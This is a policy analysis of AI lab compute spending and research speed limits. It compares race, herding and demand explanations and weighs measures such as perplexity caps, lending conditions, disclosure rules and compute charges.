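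A monthly limit also lets risk accumulate. A lab exactly at the limit for 18 months would run about a 17% chance of catastrophe. Over the 69 months that Gan's labs take under a common rule, the chance would be 50%. A rule that slowed labs down would therefore need a limit on total risk as well.

Leicht expects that if nobody prepares a good system, a frightened government will take crude measures, such as shutting down a lab or two. That possibility gives even a racing lab a reason to help design the rules.

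### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI's capability in November. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said those limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improve.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Each lab would promise not to go below a shared perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

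This has an advantage over limiting computing. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. An efficient lab could get around a limit on computing, but its efficiency would show up in its perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

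Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Altman and Brockman's proposal four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. Labs measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so a racing lab that reached the limit would do more reinforcement learning.

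Labs usually try to make their models look better on tests, but this limit would give them a reason to make the models look worse. A lab could leave material resembling the test out of pretraining, then teach the same skills later.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because labs would put more effort into the other stages of training. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading labs' private models.

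Even a much smaller effect would slow the labs more than anything they have agreed to. Pachocki's plan also allows for measurements besides perplexity, and a lab would find it harder to game several at once.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to do less research can be illegal collusion. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Safety isn't necessarily a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

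Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to cut spending. In the $3 trillion contest, all four firms would profit from agreeing to halve their spending, even if AI were perfectly safe.

However, the law may treat some safety agreements more leniently. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Gan would distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. This distinction is sensible, but the guidance concerns companies that do research or set standards together, so it might not cover companies that agree to do less research.

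The effect on customers is also uncertain. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing from research to customers, who get more use of existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

A law would carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement. US companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, and once it passed, each company would have to slow down. This is one reason Amodei wants speed limits in legislation. Labs could also make promises separately, as Pachocki suggests, but identical promises might look like an agreement if the labs had met to discuss them. The regular meetings under the White House Accord may already raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites.

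Legislation would avoid the collusion problem but could still protect the companies that helped write it. For example, a limit on the share of its computing that each company can use for research would restrict a small lab with few customers much more than an established one that already uses most of its computing to serve customers.

### Rivals abroad

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which could catch up while American labs slowed down. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they would have fewer American advances to copy. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and may steal American algorithms and models.

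How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese labs are nine months behind American labs and moving at the same speed, and the American labs then slow to half speed. If the Chinese labs copy nothing, they catch up in 18 months. If half of their progress comes from copying, and that half also slows to half speed, they take 36 months. Copying therefore gives American labs more time to go slowly, but only a limited amount, and nobody knows the true proportion. Better protection against theft would slow Chinese labs directly by reducing the copying, but an American slowdown would then slow them less.

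Leicht thinks China is no longer a decisive objection in Washington. He believes the US lead is large enough, and the pace of change alarming enough, for Congress or the president to act without a deal. This political judgment doesn't show that the lead would last through a long slowdown.

Foreign competition also affects which measure is best. Full publication would do the most to slow a race among American labs, but it would give their discoveries to everyone else. Limiting research while keeping the results private avoids this problem. For a longer slowdown, the US would need Chinese labs to slow down too, and each country would need a way to check on the other. Amodei wants the US to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Controls that slow Chinese labs give American ones more time, but they may make China less willing to let inspectors into its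 data centers.

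## What would slow a herd, and the cost of choosing the wrong explanation

A company in a race slows down when speed earns it less, whereas an executive protecting her reputation slows down when she can spend less without looking incompetent. A board or a regulator might arrange that quite cheaply. In the earlier example, the $50 billion data center brought in $48 billion from its own return and the competitive gain, and the chief executive built it because avoiding blame counted for as much as another $5 billion in company value. That figure is her personal cost of $5 million divided by her 0.1% stake in the company. She would stop building if it fell below the project's $2 billion shortfall. Her directors could bring that about by convincing her that a lone mistake would cost her less than $2 million, or by raising her stake above 0.25%.

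### Whom boards compare executives with

The best evidence that people copy whoever they are judged against comes from medicine. American courts once judged doctors accused of malpractice by what other doctors nearby did, and many states later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) compares how often doctors used various treatments and tests before and after the switch. The gap between a state's rates and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. Frakes found no sign that patients' health changed, so the doctors weren't necessarily adopting better practices.

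A technology company's board could also judge a data center against the plan that justified it, including the price, the utilization and the date when customers were supposed to arrive, rather than against peers' results. But in Zwiebel's theory, peers' results help a board separate skill from luck, so a board that ignored them might blame an executive for a slump nobody could have foreseen.

Changing pay contracts may do little to slow herding, because neither Alphabet's contracts nor Bustamante and Frésard's study provides much evidence that relative pay drives copying. If directors informally compare AI companies when deciding which executives to dismiss, slowing herding would require them to change that habit, and outsiders could hardly check whether they had.

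### A prominent company that spends less

In the earlier example of two managers, observers put the chance that a manager is able at only 13% if she stays out alone and demand turns out strong. Suppose instead that she has two rivals, one who has built and one who has stayed out. If she also stays out and demand turns out strong, the figure is 29%. The decision of the rival who stayed out also suggests that he had an unfavorable forecast like hers, which lowers the chance of strong demand to 35%. On average, observers would then put her chance of being able at 50% if she stayed out and 40% if she built, so one rival staying out is enough for her to follow her own forecast and stay out too.

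An executive's companion in holding back has to be someone her board takes seriously, and he has to have chosen to stay out. Apple isn't a cloud company, and Microsoft's forecast cut in October 2026 wasn't a choice. Microsoft's retreat in early 2025 came closer, but other executives probably concluded from its quick reversal that holding back is a mistake.

Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-Industry Timing of Earnings Warnings*, found that companies were more likely to warn investors of poor profits soon after a peer had done so, apparently because their managers would then look less to blame. But warning investors costs much less than canceling a data center, and companies in the same industry often have the same bad news. There seems to be no comparable evidence that one company's restraint leads others to cancel large investments.

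### Reasons that don't look like doubt

If a regulator tells every company to postpone construction, observers learn nothing about an executive's forecast when she postpones, so in the example their estimate of her ability stays at 50% instead of falling to 33%. She can postpone without embarrassment and save her shareholders the $1 billion that building would have lost on average.

An optional excuse works less well, because an executive who used it would reveal doubts. Banks had this problem in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window risked making them look desperate. The Fed then began auctioning loans to many banks at once, which largely solved the problem because no bank had to be seen seeking help alone. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, found that banks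 were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more interest to avoid the window.

An excuse can also work by making a decision look informed. In *Justifying Dissent*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) asked American liberals whether they would post a message opposing the movement to defund the police. More of them agreed when the message implied they had first read scientific evidence for that view, and other people judged them less harshly. A chief executive who could cite an independent demand forecast might get similar protection, though she would be risking far more.

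Lenders and insurers could give companies a reason to slow down without any new law. A lender might refuse to finance a data center until customers had signed contracts for 70% of it, as property lenders often do with office buildings. An executive could then tell her board that the bank had insisted. This condition would affect companies that borrow, which now include Alphabet, but not those that pay from their own cash. Lenders may also be following one another. If so, each would be tempted to drop the condition once a competitor did, which a financial regulator could prevent by imposing it on all of them.

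Cover alone may not be enough, since no hyperscaler used the September endorsements of a slower pace to justify a smaller budget in October.

### What investors can see

Every quarter, investors learn what each hyperscaler spends, but not what the spending earns. In *Artificial Intelligence*, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, describes proposals it has filed asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report their AI revenue and the revenue they would need to earn a competitive return. The group says none of them has disclosed either figure, but Amazon has said that its AI business brings in more than $25 billion a year. Investors still can't calculate a return from that revenue without the matching costs.

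Publishing returns would not necessarily stop a herd. In the example of two managers, everybody eventually learns whether demand was strong, but the second manager copies the first anyway, because a weak market makes both of them look unlucky. Published returns would help more if they revealed differences between companies, such as which ones had paid too much or built capacity where nobody wanted it. Even this could backfire, because in Zwiebel's theory better information about an executive's peers gives her more reason to conform.

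*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) argues that letting an employer see the consequences of a decision usually helps, but letting the employer see the decision itself can make people conform. Some evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee members learned in 1993 that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) also found that less experienced members conformed more, but they also seemed to prepare better, and the researchers thought the change was beneficial on balance.

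By this reasoning, quarterly spending forecasts are the wrong kind of transparency for AI companies, because rivals and investors can compare them years before anyone knows the results of that spending. Companies could stop publishing them, but investors would then know less about how their money was being spent.

Returns on AI are also hard to measure. According to The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off*, businesses that buy AI often get uncertain or incomplete answers about whether it pays off, partly because the benefits take time to appear in their accounts. A cloud company can count what those customers pay today, but it can't know whether they will renew if the customers don't know themselves.

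Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from saying more. *Microsoft Faces Shareholder Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Spending Cover-Up* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that shareholders sued Microsoft on June 12, 2026, for allegedly inflating its share price by hiding slower growth at Azure and the need to invest billions in AI infrastructure. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the plaintiff as a Michigan pension fund and puts the loss from the January fall in Microsoft's shares at $357 billion. The suit concerns what Microsoft told investors, not whether the spending was wise. An executive who published a detailed forecast and missed it would give lawyers more evidence to use, although US law protects forecasts that come with proper warnings.

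The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, may also require companies to disclose less. Its chairman has discussed letting them omit required information that isn't material, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Alphabet could hardly omit its AI budget on those grounds, but it might omit the returns on a single data center.

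### Judging how an executive decided

A board can see things investors can't, including the forecast an executive had when she decided. In the example, if her directors read the bad forecast, they put the chance that she is able at 33% on average whether she builds or stays out. Copying no longer hides the forecast, so she may as well do what is best for shareholders.

She would then have a reason to press her planners for a more favorable forecast. Directors could make this harder by asking the planners to send them the forecast directly, before rivals announce their budgets, and by keeping it to compare with the result.

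*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research showing that people usually think more carefully when they have to justify how they reached a decision than when they answer only for how it turned out. The review also found that people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. Directors who have told everyone that AI is the company's future may therefore get an enthusiastic forecast however carefully they design the process. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and it doesn't show that boards can stop companies from copying one another's investments.

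The law already works roughly this way. American courts rarely punish directors for decisions that turn out badly if the directors were honest, well informed and free of conflicts of interest. An executive who stayed out of AI after careful study would have little to fear from a court, so any fear of blame must come from her board and investors.

### How much shareholders can do

Hoffman claims that only shareholders can stop the spending, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet have enough votes to block them. Even if every other investor supported the SOC proposal, it would fail with 39% of the vote at Meta and 47% at Alphabet. Amazon's investors could pass it, though the company wouldn't normally have to comply.

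Investors haven't shown much interest in such proposals so far. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% of votes in 2026, down from 21.4% in 2024. Founders' votes explain only part of this. The AI proposal most popular with Meta's outside investors, on the risks of misusing other people's data to train models, won 10.2% of all votes, or about a quarter of those Zuckerberg doesn't control. Yet most outside investors at both Meta and Alphabet voted to end the founders' extra votes, so they will oppose management when they care enough. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, says investors are increasingly examining how companies govern AI spending. A proposal asking companies to disclose the return on hundreds of billions of dollars of this spending may therefore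 do better than earlier AI proposals.

A shareholder proposal may not reach a vote, because on September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the federal rule that makes companies put qualifying proposals on the ballot. State law and each company's own rules would decide instead (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). In early December, shareholder advocates were lobbying Congress against the repeal, using talking points published by McRitchie (*Lobby Day*, 2026).

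In 2025 the SEC rejected some of Amazon's requests to exclude shareholder proposals, and four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude went to a vote. In 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude reached the ballot. That April, SOC Investment Group joined other investors in urging votes against Amazon's directors over the exclusions.

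The largest fund companies could have more influence than any shareholder proposal, but they have become less willing to press companies to change. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from climate measures. In 2024 Texas and other states sued all three, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A fund company that told four rival hyperscalers to build less might face a similar suit. Asking each one how it decides how much to build would be safer. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has been more willing to defy management. Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reports that the fund supported a resolution on government AI contracts despite Alphabet's opposition.

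### Longer-term pay

An executive who can't sell her shares for ten years will still own them when a bad data center starts to lose money, so she loses more if she copies a rival against her own forecast. But longer-term pay usually encourages companies to invest. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies slowed their investment growth when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become available to sell. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) compared companies where shareholders narrowly approved proposals for longer-term pay with companies where they narrowly rejected them. The companies that approved the proposals went on to invest more in innovation and perform better.

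Both results suggest that an executive who believes in AI would spend more if her pay were longer-term, though neither concerns copying. Amazon's chief executive already has an award that pays out over ten years, and Amazon has the largest AI budget. Longer-term pay might make executives' decisions more honest, but it may not make AI budgets smaller.

### Crashes, research and useful copying

A herd can reverse suddenly, so giving every doubtful executive an excuse to cut back at the same time could set off a crash. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates that US business spending on computers, telecom equipment and data center buildings equaled 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. A sudden return to that average would cut spending by 1.2% of GDP. Foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss because American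 companies import much of the equipment.

Asian exporters would be particularly exposed. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that world trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 but would have grown about 4.6% without AI-related products. In Singapore, technology-related industries provided about three quarters of economic growth in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan's main share index fell by a record number of points amid uncertainty about US data center policy after the midterm elections, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

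The same article argues that the longer the boom lasts, the greater the damage will be. If so, waiting isn't safe either, and it would be better to let doubts emerge gradually. A regulator could tighten lending conditions in steps, for example by requiring signed customers for 30% of a data center in the first year, 50% in the second and 70% in the third. Executives with the worst forecasts would then cut spending first, instead of everyone waiting for a single shock.

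A crash might also make AI less safe. Labs owe large minimum payments for computing, so a lab that lost its investors would have to cut other spending, possibly on safety work, or release products sooner to earn money.

Even an orderly cut in construction may not slow AI research much. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its computing for research and the rest for customers, and then loses a fifth of its total capacity. It can maintain its research by cutting the computing it uses for customers by 22%. It would lose revenue and might eventually have to cut research too, but a lab that expected a large prize for being first would put that off as long as it could. Measures against herding in capital spending would therefore mainly reduce waste, and would slow dangerous research only indirectly.

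Finally, some copying is worth keeping, so boards would do better to stop comparing budgets than to stop comparing themselves with other companies altogether. Investors proposed more formal board oversight of AI at Alphabet, pointing out that Meta, Microsoft and others had already given this job to board committees. In a press release from SHARE, a Canadian shareholder advocacy group, Rasmus Bessing of the Danish pension company PFA said investors expected the same of Alphabet. The proposal won only 3.7% of the vote, but Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices depends on the same kind of comparison.

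### What happens if officials are wrong

The next table shows what would probably happen if officials chose measures to suit one explanation and another were true.

| Measures chosen | If it is a race | If it is a herd | If it is shared demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **For a race:** inspections and enforced speed limits | Labs slow down | Labs slow down, but a respectable excuse might have been enough | Research slows, but companies keep building for customers |
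| **For a herd:** excuses and changed comparisons | A company that slows down alone loses ground | Executives follow their own forecasts | Little changes |
| **For shared demand:** higher costs or limits on how customers may use AI | Companies buy less computing but still compete to be first | Executives cut only if the loss outweighs their fear of blame | Companies build less |

Mistaking a race for a herd is the more dangerous error if speed makes a catastrophe more likely. In the contest for a $3 trillion prize, a company that halves its spending while its rivals don't loses about $40 billion on average, even if investors praise it. Its rivals might also take its customers and best researchers, leaving the most cautious company with less influence over the industry. Officials might spend a year or two waiting for the other companies to follow.

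Mistaking a herd for a race mostly wastes money. Governments might spend years negotiating inspections when executives needed only a good reason to wait. They could also make the herding worse by paying companies to go faster. Suppose the $50 billion data center would earn only $40 billion, with the same $4 billion competitive gain and $5 billion of avoided blame. It is then worth $49 billion to the chief executive, so she doesn't build it. A 5% subsidy lowers the price to $47.5 billion, so she builds. Her shareholders lose $3.5 billion and taxpayers lose $2.5 billion.

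If companies are simply meeting demand, officials who wanted to slow them down would have to make computing more expensive or restrict what customers can do with it. They would also need a reason other than wasteful spending, because customers are getting something they want to pay for.

Giving companies an excuse to stop spending would be an easy first step. If they kept spending after their boards and lenders had given them every opportunity to stop, herding would look less likely. But if the companies are in a race, waiting could do harm, so a government that takes the danger seriously has little reason to hold off preparing binding limits until it sees the result.

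Some measures would help whichever explanation is right.

| Measure | Why it helps in a race | Why it helps in a herd | Why it helps under shared demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A binding limit on every lab's research computing | No lab can get ahead by ignoring it | Nobody looks timid for obeying it | Labs can't turn growing sales into faster research |
| Outside evaluators at every lab, who publish what they find | Each lab can check what its rivals are doing | An executive can cite the findings when she delays | Customers can avoid models that look unsafe |
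| A charge on new computing capacity | The same budget buys less computing | The return has to clear a higher cost | Fewer data centers are worth building |

The binding limit is the only one of these that directly controls the pace of research. It wouldn't prevent a financial crash, because companies could still build as many data centers as they liked to serve customers. Evaluators would help least if shared demand is the right explanation, since many customers would probably accept some risk for a better or cheaper model.

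The charge would reduce construction the most. The chief executive in the original example builds because the three terms add up to $53 billion, so a charge of more than 6% on the $50 billion price would stop her. Officials wouldn't need to know which of the three terms was too large. In the contest for a prize, a charge of 25% would leave each firm's best budget unchanged, but that budget would buy 20% less computing. But the charge would fall on hospitals and safety researchers as well as on labs trying to build the next model, and companies could avoid it by building abroad.
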